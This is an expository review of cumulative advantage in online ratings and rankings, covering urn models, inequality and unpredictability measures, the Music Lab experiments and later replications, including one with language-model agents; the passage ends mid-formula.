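# Cumulative Advantage in Online Ratings and Rankings: Feedback, Inequality and Fairness

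## What cumulative advantage is and how a popularity ranking produces it

Cumulative advantage is a process in which present success raises the chance of further success, independently of merit. The idea comes from the sociology of science, where it described recognition for research. Online, it applies to any item that a website ranks or recommends, such as a song, product, post, seller or worker's profile. These items compete for the attention of people who will look at only a few, and many sites put the ones that earlier users chose at the top.

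A popularity ranking creates a feedback loop. Users choose among the items they see, and the site counts their choices. It uses the counts to order the items, or shows them beside the items as a number or a badge. Later users choose from this new display, and the site adds their choices to the counts. An item that got ahead by accident in the first hour is easier to find in the second, so more people try it, and some of them choose it.

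*Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues, 2022) illustrates one turn of the loop with five books on the same topic. From best to worst, the books are Q, Z, T, R and S, but their order by sales is T, R, Z, Q, S. A customer has time to inspect three of them, and the chance that a book comes up first is inversely proportional to its sales rank, so T is five times as likely to come first as S. Suppose the customer sees R, Z and T. The customer correctly picks Z, the best of the three, and Z's sales count rises by one. Q is better still, but it ranked fourth in sales, and the customer missed it only because it was not among the three inspected.

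Ratings, rankings and recommendations can all take part in such a loop, in different ways. A rating is a score from someone who has tried the item, such as three stars out of five. The average rating does not rise just because more people vote, so ratings feed the loop mainly when a site sorts by them or when users take a large number of votes as a sign of popularity. A ranking is an ordered list, and in a popularity ranking the order depends on how often earlier users chose, bought or approved each item. *Ranking-Based Rich-Get-Richer Processes* (Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic, 2023) gives examples: Reddit used to order comments by upvotes, Google Scholar used to order articles by citations, and Amazon lets shoppers sort by number of reviews. A recommendation is a selection for one user, which the software typically works out from that user's history and the choices of similar people.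 Popularity often enters that calculation too, but two users may see different items, whereas a plain popularity ranking shows everyone the same items at the top.

### Merton, Price and two senses of the term

The best-known name for this pattern, the Matthew effect, comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who took it from the verse in the Gospel of Matthew that begins "unto every one that hath shall be given". *The Matthew Effect in Science* (Merton, 1968) drew on interviews that Harriet Zuckerman had conducted with Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly observed that eminent scientists get too much credit for their contributions, while unknown scientists get too little for comparable ones. Because the laureates benefited from this pattern, their testimony was more believable than a complaint from those who lost out would have been.

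The word "comparable" is important, so Merton concentrated on papers with several authors and on discoveries that two people made independently, where the merit of the work is about the same on both sides. *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (Merton, 1988) describes two papers that the biologists R. C. Lewontin and J. L. Hubby wrote together and published back to back, taking turns as senior author. Lewontin was much better known to the readers. The paper with him as senior author drew about 525 citations and the other about 310, a difference both men attributed to the Matthew effect. The comparison is imperfect because one paper described a method and the other applied it to natural populations, and readers may have had more use for the results.

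Merton also saw that fame affects what people choose to read. His 1968 article cites a finding that a chemist reads only about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals. With so many articles to choose from, a familiar name on a paper can decide whether anybody opens it. A shopper facing several hundred near-identical phone cases has much the same problem.

By 1988 Merton had defined cumulative advantage as a process in which initial advantages in training, position and resources bring further advantages, so that the gap between haves and have-nots widens "until dampened by countervailing processes". Read literally, the verse from Matthew implies that inequality grows without limit, but Merton warned against assuming that a local trend will continue indefinitely.

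The historian of science Derek de Solla Price turned the idea into a probability model in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). He started from the observation that a much-cited paper is more likely than a little-cited one to receive the next citation. In the model, new papers keep arriving, and their citations go to existing papers in proportion to the number of successes each already has. Under strict proportionality, a paper with no citations would never receive one, so Price counted publication itself as the first success. Any website that ranks purely by count has the same problem with new items.

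Writers have since used "cumulative advantage" in a strict sense and a loose one. In the strict sense, success causes further success, so fewer people would choose an item today if it had been less popular yesterday. In the loose sense, the term means only that gaps grow over time. Bask and Bask (2015) argue in *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis* that researchers should measure the process that generates inequality rather than the diverging paths it produces. They measure the rate at which a process amplifies a small initial difference. They reserve "cumulative advantage" for the rise of a single person and call the process that drives people apart the "Matthew mechanism", but for rankings these labels matter less than the distinction between process and outcome.

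Cumulative advantage in the strict sense requires more than a growing gap, which can arise without feedback. Suppose 100 people a day try each of two songs, and 60 of them download the first while 40 download the second. The first song leads by 200 downloads after ten days and by 2,000 after a hundred. No download has caused another. The lead grows because the first song has a higher conversion rate, the share of people who download a song after trying it.

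### The Pólya urn

The simplest model of cumulative advantage in the strict sense is an urn with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The mathematician George Pólya used this model for the spread of infectious disease, among other things. It also describes two equally good songs, A and B, that start with one download each, where each new download goes to a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far.

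The first new download is a fair coin toss. If A gets it, the counts stand at 2 to 1 and A's chance of getting the next one is 2/3. If A gets that too, its chance of getting the third is 3/4. The probability that A gets all three is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4. If every download were a fair coin toss, it would be 1/8.

A can win two of the three downloads in three orders. The order A, A, B has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The orders A, B, A and B, A, A each have probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. The total probability that A wins exactly two downloads is therefore also 1/4. By symmetry, A has the same probability of winning one download or none, so all four results are equally likely.

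The same holds for any number of downloads. Suppose A gets k of n new downloads and B gets the rest. Whatever order they come in, the numerators of the successive probabilities are 1, 2, …, k for A and 1, 2, …, n − k for B, and the denominators are 2, 3, …, n + 1. Each particular order therefore has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, and multiplying the two expressions gives 1/(n + 1) for every k. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the limiting result: A's share settles at a fixed value, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A therefore ends with less than 25% of the downloads in a quarter of all histories and more than 75% in another quarter, so in half of all histories one of two identical songs gets at least three quarters of the downloads.

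In this model, each download of A makes A more likely to win the next one, yet its market share still settles. Suppose A has 60 downloads and B has 40. A will win the next download with probability 60%, so its expected share afterwards is still 60%. Each new download also moves the share less as the total grows. The hundredth can move it by about one percentage point, and the ten-thousandth by about a hundredth of a point. A's lead of 20 downloads tends to grow to 200 and later to 2,000, while its lead in market share stays the same on average. The feedback therefore preserves early luck that would average out if people chose independently.

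Chance affects the outcome most early in a market, when songs have few downloads. If each song starts with one download, the song that gets the first new download finishes ahead in three histories out of four. If each starts with ten, Pemantle's general formula implies that one of them ends with 75% or more of the downloads in fewer than two histories out of a hundred.

A small change to the rule can completely alter the long-run result. Suppose each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one ball of the other colour. The feedback looks nearly as strong as before, but Pemantle's survey includes a theorem that the shares now converge to one half each, with certainty. At that rate, halving an early lead would take more downloads than any real market will ever see, so the theorem is not useful for forecasting whether a song that fell behind will catch up.

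In Pólya's urn, each black ball drawn lowers the chance of red, so failure breeds failure just as success breeds success. Price objected to this "double-edged" effect because a year without citations is not an event in a paper's history. He therefore changed the rule so that drawing red, a success, adds a red ball and drawing black, a failure, adds nothing. If an urn starts with one ball of each colour, the chance of a first success is 1/2, of a second 2/3 and of a third 3/4, and drawing stops at the first failure. Of 1,000 identical urns, on average 500 have no successes, about 91 have ten or more, and about ten have a hundred or more. Citation counts have roughly the same long, thin tail of very high values, which this model produces without any difference in merit.

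Which of the two urns better describes an online market depends on whether an item loses out when its rivals succeed. Price's version is closer if a user's interest in one post takes nothing away from another. In a ranked list, it usually does take something away, because an item that gains no popularity moves down as others overtake it.

### When rank confers the advantage

In the Pólya urn, an item's advantage depends on the size of its lead, so a song with 500,001 downloads has practically no edge over one with 500,000. A popularity ranking puts that song first and gives it the full position effect, the extra attention an item gets only because it is ranked higher, just as if it led by a million downloads.

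Analytis and colleagues study processes of this kind, in which the next step depends only on the current order of the items. One of their examples is an urn where each colour has a fixed appeal plus a bonus for its current rank. The chance that the next ball added is a given colour is that colour's appeal plus bonus, divided by the total for all colours. Suppose two songs each have an appeal of 1, with a bonus of 1 for first place and none for second. Each new download then goes to the leader with probability 2/3 and to the other song with probability 1/3. The songs may change places a few times at the start, but a song that is one download ahead has an even chance of keeping its lead for good, and a song that is five ahead has 31 chances in 32.

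Analytis and colleagues prove that in a broad class of such processes the ranking eventually stops changing, with probability one, and the final order then determines the final shares. The two songs can end only with two thirds for A and one third for B, or the reverse. Chance determines which song wins, and the strength of the position effect determines the size of its share. In Pólya's urn, by contrast, the shares can settle at any split.

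The items need not be equally good. The standard computer-science model of clicks, which Analytis and colleagues also analyse, multiplies the probability that a user examines a link, which depends on its position, by the probability that the user then finds it relevant, which depends on the link alone. Suppose 90% of users examine the first position and 50% examine the second. Suppose also that 60% would find link A relevant and 40% would find link B relevant.

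| Order on the page | Clicks on A per 100 users | Clicks on B per 100 users | Does the order reproduce itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, B second | 54 | 20 | Yes |
| B first, A second | 30 | 36 | Yes |

Either order can therefore last. If B happens to gain the lead early, it collects 36 clicks to A's 30 and may stay on top indefinitely, a state that economists call lock-in. An order can be final only if it gives each link more clicks than the link below it. If 80% of users examined the second position instead of 50%, the lower row would change, and A would get 48 clicks from second place, overtake B, and keep the lead. So the worse link can hold first place only where the difference in attention between the positions outweighs the difference in relevance between the links. Even in the 50% case, B's lead is smaller than A's would be, since B takes about 55% of the clicks in first place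 and A takes 73%.

The result assumes that users examine higher positions more often and that relevance stays fixed, but it does not depend on this particular model of clicking. Analytis and colleagues show that the same reasoning applies when users stop at the first acceptable link and when popularity is only one of several factors in the ranking score.

### Other causes of unequal success

We would also expect very unequal success if people simply agreed about which items are better. The economist Sherwin Rosen set out the classic version of this view in 1981. As Adler (2005) summarises it in *Stardom and Talent*, artists differ in talent, and recordings make it cheap for everyone to hear the best one, so nobody has much reason to settle for the second best. A small difference in talent can then produce an enormous difference in sales. Popularity plays no causal part in this account, so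 the same artist would still sell the most if there were no counts or charts.

The economist Moshe Adler doubts that talent and cheap copying fully explain why stars are rich, and reports an argument by Lex Borghans and Loek Groot against that explanation. Suppose two consumers would each pay up to $2 for the better artist and $1 for the lesser one, and copies cost nothing. If the better artist charges $1.50, the lesser one can charge 25 cents and take both customers. Competition therefore holds the star's price down to $1. This argument concerns income, however. Where songs or videos are free, no one can undercut the star, so Rosen's account of why choices concentrate on the best item stands.

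Adler's own theory, first published in 1985, explains how stars emerge among equally talented artists. Enjoying art takes knowledge, which people build up by listening, talking with friends and reading about the artist. Conversation and press coverage are easier to find for a popular artist, so consumers benefit from following one. They choose at random at first, one artist happens to end up with more followers, and others switch to that artist. Success therefore causes further success, which meets the strict definition of cumulative advantage. A high position in a popularity ranking brings an item more visitors without making it more enjoyable, whereas in Adler's theory the star's popularity itself adds to fans' enjoyment and would do so even if every chart disappeared.

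According to Adler's theory, people enjoy a star's work more than an obscure rival's because they know the star's work better, and they conclude that the rival is less talented. Differences in success therefore create matching differences in apparent talent, which makes merit hard to measure.

Some products, such as messaging apps, become more useful as more people use them. The sociologists DiMaggio and Garip, reviewing research on network effects, list these externalities alongside social learning and normative pressure as ways in which other people's adoption of a practice influences one's own. They focus on inequality between people. Because people tend to have friends like themselves, a useful practice spreads fastest among those who already have advantages. In a market for products, a dominant messaging app may owe its position to feedback and still be the right choice for a new user,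 because the other users are part of what it offers. Being in first place doesn't make a song a better choice in this way unless its listeners care about sharing it.

An initial lead can also come from paid promotion. Adler mentions authors who buy copies of their own books to get onto the bestseller list and musicians who pay disc jockeys to play their records. If sales fall back as soon as the payments stop, promotion alone explains the success. But a popularity ranking counts the purchased copies like any others, so they move the book up the list, where other customers are more likely to see it. Sales may then hold up after the payments stop, because cumulative advantage extends the initial lead from promotion.

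### Why one observed history cannot identify the cause

These explanations can all apply in one market, and it is often impossible to tell them apart from sales records alone. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2025) illustrates this difficulty by comparing Pólya's urn with a world that has no feedback. In that world, a hidden number p is drawn first, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each download then goes to song A with probability p, regardless of earlier downloads. The number p represents a fixed difference in appeal between the two songs.

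The two worlds give every sequence of downloads the same probability. For example, the sequence A, A, B had probability 1/12 in the urn. In the world of fixed appeal, its probability is the average of p × p × (1 − p) over all values of p, which is also 1/12. Even with complete download records for a million pairs of songs, a researcher could not tell statistically which explanation was correct.

An influential model of scientific careers assigns each scientist a fixed factor, Q, and treats the impact of every paper as Q multiplied by luck. It fits citation records well, and its fit has counted as evidence that cumulative advantage plays little part in careers. Gelastopoulos and colleagues construct an alternative model in which all scientists start out identical. The expected impact of a scientist's next paper, on a logarithmic scale, is a weighted average of a common starting value and the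 scientist's record so far. This feedback model fits the records of 2,908 scientists exactly as well as the original. They also prove that every model of fixed differences has a feedback counterpart that generates identical data, and that mixtures of the two in any proportion fit too.

This does not prove that feedback is the true explanation. Researchers have long known of the opposite mistake, in which hidden differences in quality are taken for cumulative advantage. Some kinds of feedback can also be distinguished from fixed appeal. If clicks on a link jump each time it moves from second place to first, a constant p cannot account for the jumps. But an outside event, such as a favourable review, might have raised both the clicks and the rank at the same time, and researchers can seldom rule that out with data from a single market.

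One way to tell cumulative advantage from merit is to study a difference in success that has nothing to do with merit. Gelastopoulos and colleagues cite a study by Bol and others of a European grant competition, which compared applicants whose evaluation scores fell just above the funding line with those just below it. The two groups were about equally good, but the winners went on to bring in later grant money at roughly twice the rate of the losers, which fixed talent does not explain. Another way is to run the same market more than once. The same items should win each time if quality decides, but different ones should win if early luck does. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) point out in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* that only one history happens outside the laboratory, so they built their own music market and ran eight copies of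 it side by side.

### Measuring inequality with the Gini coefficient

Measuring how unequal a market has become is much easier than explaining why. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient. Salganik and colleagues compute it by adding up the absolute difference in market share for every ordered pair of items, so that each pair counts twice, and dividing by twice the number of items times the sum of the shares. When the shares add up to 1, the divisor is twice the number of items.

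If four songs have 400, 300, 200 and 100 downloads, their shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The differences between the six pairs of shares are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 1.0. Counting each pair twice gives 2.0, and dividing by 8 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25.

| Shares of the four songs | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.25 |
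| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.45 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.75 |

The Gini coefficient reaches its maximum when one item has a total monopoly. That maximum is one minus one divided by the number of items, so it is 0.5 for two songs, 0.75 for four and about 0.98 for 48, although people often describe the scale as running from 0 to 1. A Gini coefficient from a small market is therefore not directly comparable with one from a large market.

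Different distributions can also have the same coefficient. A market in which one song has half the downloads and the other three have a sixth each scores 0.25, the same as the evenly stepped market in the table. Nor does the coefficient depend on which song has which share. It would still be 0.25 if the best song had the 10% share and the worst had the 40% share.

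## Inequality and unpredictability: experiments that replay the same market

The Gini coefficient measures how unequal a market is, but not whether the same items would win if the market started over. To measure that, we use unpredictability, the average difference in an item's market share between parallel worlds. Parallel worlds are copies of one market that have the same items and similar people but develop independently.

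A market can score high on one measure and low on the other. The table gives the market shares of four songs in two parallel worlds, with the songs always listed in the same order.

| First world | Second world | Gini coefficient in each world | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.45 | 0 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 10%, 10%, 10%, 70% | 0.45 | 0.30 |

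In the top row, the same song dominates in both worlds. In the middle row, success is more evenly spread, but the bestseller of one world comes last in the other.

Feedback can produce the pattern in the top row. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) analyses a model in which shoppers respond to each other's purchases but the site orders products by quality instead of popularity. The best product almost surely ends up with the entire market, so inequality is at its maximum, but a rerun would have the same winner. When songs are close in quality, Salganik and colleagues expect roughly the reverse, with smaller gaps in popularity but more doubt about which song leads.

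To calculate unpredictability, take one song and two worlds, and find the difference between the song's two market shares, ignoring the sign. Average this over all pairs of worlds, and then over all songs. If m_ij is the market share of song i in world j, and there are W worlds and S songs, then:

u_i = (sum of |m_ij − m_ik| over all pairs of worlds j and k) ÷ (W(W − 1)/2)

U = (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_S) ÷ S

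The bottom row of the table has a single pair of worlds. The four differences are 0.6, 0, 0 and 0.6, so U is 0.3.

The formula requires at least two worlds, but we can observe only one in a real market. In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) imagine rerunning history for the first Harry Potter book, which sold millions of copies after eight publishers rejected it. If its market share were the same in every rerun, a good enough forecaster could in principle have predicted it. If the share varied, even complete knowledge of the book and its readers would leave some uncertainty.

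### The Music Lab experiments

Salganik and colleagues built their artificial market, Music Lab, as a website and ran two experiments on it between October 2004 and March 2005. The first had 7,149 participants and the second 7,192. Most came from Bolt, a website popular with American teenagers. Participants knew they were taking part in a study of musical taste, and in return they could download free songs.

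Participants saw a menu of 48 songs. When they clicked on a song, it played, and they rated it from one star ("I hate it") to five ("I love it"), decided whether to download it, and returned to the menu. The site randomly assigned a fifth of participants, about 1,400 in each experiment, to an independent group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the others among eight influence worlds of about 700 people each, where the menu also showed how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. The counts began at zero, and participants did not know there were other worlds.

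In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a three-column grid, in a random order for each person, so the download counts were the only popularity signal. In the second, they appeared in a single column. Participants in the influence worlds saw this column sorted by downloads, which added a position effect, while the independent group saw it in random order.

The songs had to be new to the listeners. The researchers drew about 200 bands from the music site PureVolume and dropped any that had toured widely or attracted many visitors to their page. Of the bands they then contacted, 51 agreed to take part, and the researchers used 48 songs, the most that would fit legibly on a screen. A college radio DJ and Bolt's music editor recognised none of them. The researchers also asked participants whether they had heard of the three bands left out and an invented one, Peter on Fire. About 14% said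 they had heard of Peter on Fire, about the same share as for the real bands.

A song's independent quality is its market share in the independent group, where listeners cannot see what others chose. Salganik and Watts prefer the word "appeal", since this share reflects the preferences of one audience rather than artistic merit. It also depends partly on titles, because listeners in this group had no other information when deciding what to play.

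### How far apart the songs ended

Popularity signals made success more unequal in all sixteen influence worlds. The Gini coefficients in the table below come from Salganik and Watts. The approximate values of U come from *Of Songs and Men*, in which Borghesi and Bouchaud fit a mathematical model to the Music Lab results. The last column converts U into the percentage of one world's downloads that would have to go to different songs to match another world's market shares (48 × U ÷ 2).

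| Condition | Gini coefficient | U | Downloads that would have to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent group | 0.24 in the first experiment, 0.19 in the second | 0.0045 | 11% |
| Counts shown, random order | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.008 | 19% |
| Counts shown, sorted by downloads | 0.45 to 0.56 | 0.013 | 31% |

Every world with a sorted list was more unequal than every world with random order. Salganik and Watts compare the difference between the two experiments to the difference in income inequality between France or Spain (about 0.34) and Nigeria or Peru (about 0.50). *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market* (2009), which reanalyses the same data, reports that in four of the worlds the most downloaded song had 19 to 40 times as many downloads as the least downloaded one.

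### Whether the same songs won again

Even the independent group has some unpredictability, because two random samples of 700 people never download exactly the same songs. To measure this baseline, Salganik and colleagues made the independent group twice as large as an influence world, split it randomly in half 1,000 times, and compared the halves each time. In both experiments, the influence worlds differed from one another more than these halves did, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

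In the first experiment, the song "This Upcoming Winter" by Ember Sky was downloaded 15, 10, 18, 40, 14, 25, 37 and 28 times in the eight influence worlds (*Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets*, Salganik, 2008). Any two of these counts differ by about 13 on average, whereas random variation between independent listeners would produce a difference of five or six. The song took 2.8% of downloads across all eight worlds, the same share as in the independent group, so feedback neither helped nor harmed it on average. But feedback made the result in any one world far less certain.

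Other songs varied more. In Princeton University's *Web of possibilities* (2008), Salganik described a song that came first in one world and 40th out of 48 in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. The best songs were the least predictable in market share, because the top places carry such large shares, while songs of middling quality were the least predictable in rank.

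Thorough market research would have been of limited use in predicting the songs' success. A forecaster with no information would predict that each of the 48 songs gets 1/48 of the downloads. In the second experiment, the errors of that forecast across all the songs add up to 0.77, on a scale from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. Using each song's share in the independent group as the forecast lowers the total to 0.65. Salganik and Watts point out that full knowledge of what people like on their own therefore removes only 16% of the error.

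It is less clear that sorting the list made the winners harder to predict than the counts alone did. Salganik and Watts put the increase in U at about 50%, slightly less than the rounded figures in the table imply, and it falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p about 0.06). Unpredictability also depends partly on inequality, because two songs that trade places change their market shares more when the gap between them is wide. If each world's market shares were assigned to the songs at random, U would be twice the Gini coefficient divided by the number of songs, or about 0.015 for a typical world in the first experiment and 0.021 in the second. The measured values are about 55% and 62% of these. By this rough calculation, sorting the list reshuffled the songs only slightly more, and most of the increase in U came from the wider gaps. The songs' average ranks were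 also almost the same in the two experiments, with a correlation of 0.93, which fits this reading.

Borghesi and Bouchaud's model also raises doubt about whether the unpredictability would persist in a larger market. In the model, a person downloads a song if the song's general attraction, the person's own taste and a bonus for popularity together exceed a threshold. A weak bonus still increases inequality, but the unpredictability disappears as the number of participants grows. Above a critical strength of about 0.29, the unpredictability remains in a market of any size. The first Music Lab experiment corresponds to a strength of about 0.17 and the second to about 0.30, almost exactly at the critical point. If the model is right, showing songs in random order with their download counts to 70,000 people per world instead of 700 would produce nearly the same chart every time. Salganik and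 Watts did not expect a longer experiment to change their results much, because unpredictability had levelled off before the end, but it could still decline slowly over tens of thousands of participants.

### Listeners who try more songs

Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted version in 2005 with 2,930 people, recruited mainly by emailing participants in an earlier, unrelated study. Nearly two thirds were 25 or older, and more of them lived outside the United States than in the original. Because they had fewer people to assign, Salganik and Watts ran only two influence worlds alongside the independent group.

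Inequality in the influence worlds was about the same as among the teenagers, but unpredictability was lower. Salganik and Watts suspect this is because the older group tried more songs, 7.2 per person in the influence worlds compared with 3.5 among the teenagers. The more songs people try, the less likely they are to all overlook a good one. The comparison is weak because it relies on a single pair of worlds, but another experiment is consistent with their explanation. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) describes a laboratory study by Antenore and others that found no effect of social influence. The study offered only ten songs, and participants had time to try them all.

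The change of audience also changed which songs did well. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by Dante, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of mostly teenage listeners, but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds of older listeners. The correlation between songs' average ranks in the two audiences was only 0.52. Success in one of these markets was almost no help in predicting success in the other. Using market shares from an influence world of older listeners to predict those in one of younger listeners reduced the forecasting error by 2%, and the reverse prediction was slightly worse than giving every song an equal share.

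### Limits of the Music Lab evidence

The first two experiments differ in more than the order of the songs. The menu changed from a grid to a column, which by itself seems to have made the independent group's choices more equal. Recruitment also changed, and the share of female participants rose from 36% to 74%. Salganik and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, but they did not randomly assign people to the two experiments. The second experiment also cannot separate the effect of a high count from that of a high position, because the top song always had both. Later experiments, including one with science stories, varied count and position separately.

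Most participants in both experiments downloaded nothing, and the mean was between 1 and 1.5 downloads. A world in the first experiment had about 830 downloads for 48 songs, or 17 per song, so a few downloads could move a song several places in the middle of the chart. This random variation makes small differences in rank unreliable, but it cannot explain a song coming first in one world and 40th in another.

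The volunteers were mostly young, took part only once and could not discuss the songs on the site. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where advertising and press coverage add to it and there are far more than 48 items. They discarded data from anyone who said a friend had recommended a particular song or band. Any leak between worlds that they missed would have made the worlds more alike and so lowered the measured unpredictability.

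### Turning the chart upside down

In the first three experiments every count was true, so songs with high counts tended to be good. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a study with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008) reassigned the songs' true download counts in reverse order, so that the least popular song appeared at the top with the highest count. "It Does What Its Told" by Go Mordecai, for example, had earned 10 downloads but was shown with 31. New participants then added their own downloads to the false counts.

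For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order. Popularity still matched independent quality less closely than it would have without the manipulation.

People also downloaded less. The figures that Salganik published for the 9,996 participants in this stage show how the loss arose.

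| World | Participants | Songs tried per person | Conversion rate | Downloads per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True counts | 2,015 | 7.2 | 20.1% | 1.44 |
| Inverted, first copy | 2,014 | 6.2 | 17.6% | 1.09 |
| Inverted, second copy | 1,970 | 6.4 | 17.1% | 1.10 |
| Independent group | 3,997 | 7.5 | 16.9% | 1.27 |

People who saw an inverted chart tried fewer songs than those who saw the true chart and downloaded a smaller share of the songs they tried, which together reduced total downloads by about a quarter. They downloaded at least as large a share of the songs they tried as the independent group did, so the shortfall relative to that group came entirely from stopping sooner. The two inverted worlds had similar results, but there was only one world with true counts, so its lead over the others may be partly due to chance.

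### Images and artificial listeners

Epstein and colleagues repeated the Music Lab design with AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals, such as a cross between a hammerhead shark and a macaw. Visitors to a website voted for the animals they liked. Some worlds displayed the vote counts and enlarged the popular animals, and others did neither. The researchers also compared a list with a "cloud" that showed all the animals at once. They ran 16 worlds, four for each combination.

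Displaying votes increased inequality (the Gini coefficient) by 0.077, from a base of about 0.62, and unpredictability (U) by 0.010, from a base of about 0.016. Both results agree with Music Lab, but the samples were small. The researchers had planned for 1,000 voters but stopped at 549, about 34 per world, because the pandemic drew press attention away from the project. They tested inequality as preregistered but changed the measure of unpredictability afterwards. They also treated pairs of worlds as independent observations even though each world belongs to several pairs, which probably makes the unpredictability result look more certain than it is.

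Even the worlds without vote counts had feedback. In every world, the 60 animals on display included 30 of the top vote-getters, so earlier votes partly determined what people saw. The experiment therefore measures the added effect of showing vote counts when the selection already favours popular animals.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) replaced Music Lab's listeners with 13 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model made choices on behalf of thousands of invented people with different backgrounds and musical tastes. For each person, it picked four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. When the songs and their counts appeared in random order, every model produced more unpredictable markets than people had in Music Lab. With a sorted list, three of the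 five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced slightly less unpredictability than people had, while the eight non-reasoning models averaged more than twice the human level. The comparison with people is loose because the models never heard the music and always had to pick exactly four songs.

Hashemi and colleagues also found that, in the human data, the earliest participants' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent quality did when the list was sorted, but less well when the order was random. Early luck therefore mattered more when it also determined a song's position. However, a reanalysis by van de Rijt found that downloads in Music Lab came to match independent quality more closely as the worlds went on.

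### When people make the items too

The 48 songs in Music Lab stayed the same, but musicians and video makers can see what is popular and adjust their work. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026), Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues let 1,008 participants both choose and create. Each of 128 chains started from one image, a 16 by 16 grid of black or white pixels. At each step, one person looked at up to 12 of the latest images, picked one, changed between 1 and 24 of its pixels, and added the result to the chain. Participants aimed to make images that later participants would pick. Each chain ran for 60 steps, producing 7,680 images in total. Half the chains showed how often earlier participants had picked each image. Each of these was paired with a chain that started from the same image but hid the numbers.

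The Gini coefficient was 0.69 with popularity shown and 0.61 with it hidden. According to a statistical model of the participants' choices, the difference came from a tendency to pick the most popular images, which was almost absent when popularity was hidden. That tendency mainly replaced choices that looked random, and people relied on the merits of the images about as much in both cases.

The researchers could not calculate U because each chain soon filled with images that existed nowhere else. Instead, they measured how quickly the chains moved away from their earlier images. Chains with visible popularity moved more slowly, so the starting point influenced them for longer. The images available in these chains at any one time were also less diverse in pixels, meaning and ancestry.

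Creators made smaller changes when they could see popularity. The odds that they turned an image into something fundamentally different were about 16% lower, and the odds that they extended an existing pattern were about 18% higher. Creators may have been responding directly to the popularity numbers, or the smaller changes may have followed from the kind of images they chose to work on. Gautheron and colleagues say that further control experiments are needed to separate these explanations.

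Epstein and colleagues found the opposite effect on diversity. In their worlds with visible votes, the animals that received votes varied more in features such as eyes, scales and feathers, and participants in some worlds came to favor eyeless underwater creatures. The results probably differ because the experiments introduced new items differently. The animal website kept 30 of its 60 places for the newest animals, however few votes they had. In the drawing experiment, every new image was a modified copy of one that somebody had just picked, so when people concentrated on a few images, the next ones resembled each other.

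Popularity signals also seem to have slowed improvement at first. A separate group of 486 people rated the images, and among those from the first 48 steps, they found images from chains with visible popularity less attractive and less creative. In the last 12 steps the gap narrowed and may have reversed. Gautheron and colleagues suggest that large changes help while the images are still crude, because almost any change is an improvement, but do more harm once the images are good. Small changes to popular images would then preserve earlier participants' improvements. The late advantage in attractiveness could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14), and testing whether it is real would require longer chains.

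## Attention and judgement: what a high rank or count changes

Researchers often use "social influence" to cover three different effects that make a popular item more popular. More people see an item when it is at the top of the page. A high download count may persuade more of them to try it. A high count or score may also change what they think of it once they have tried it. The first two effects concern attention, and the third concerns judgement.

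Whether a high rank or count changes only attention or also judgement determines whether a site can still find out which items are good. Suppose two songs are equally good, and 40% of the people who hear either one would download it. The first is at the top of the chart, where 500 people try it and 200 download it. The second is far down the list, where 50 people try it and 20 download it. The first song has ten times as many downloads, but both have a conversion rate (downloads divided by tries) of 40%, so the site can see that they are equally good. Now suppose the first song's high count also persuades some listeners that they like it, and 250 of the 500 download it. Its conversion rate is now 50%, and the site's records look the same as they would if it were the better song.

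### A model with two stages

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, built a model of the Music Lab experiments that separates attention from judgement. A listener first picks a song to try and then decides whether to download it. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2015), in *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets*, give the formula for the first step:

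chance of trying song i = v_i × (α × A_i + D_i) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all songs)

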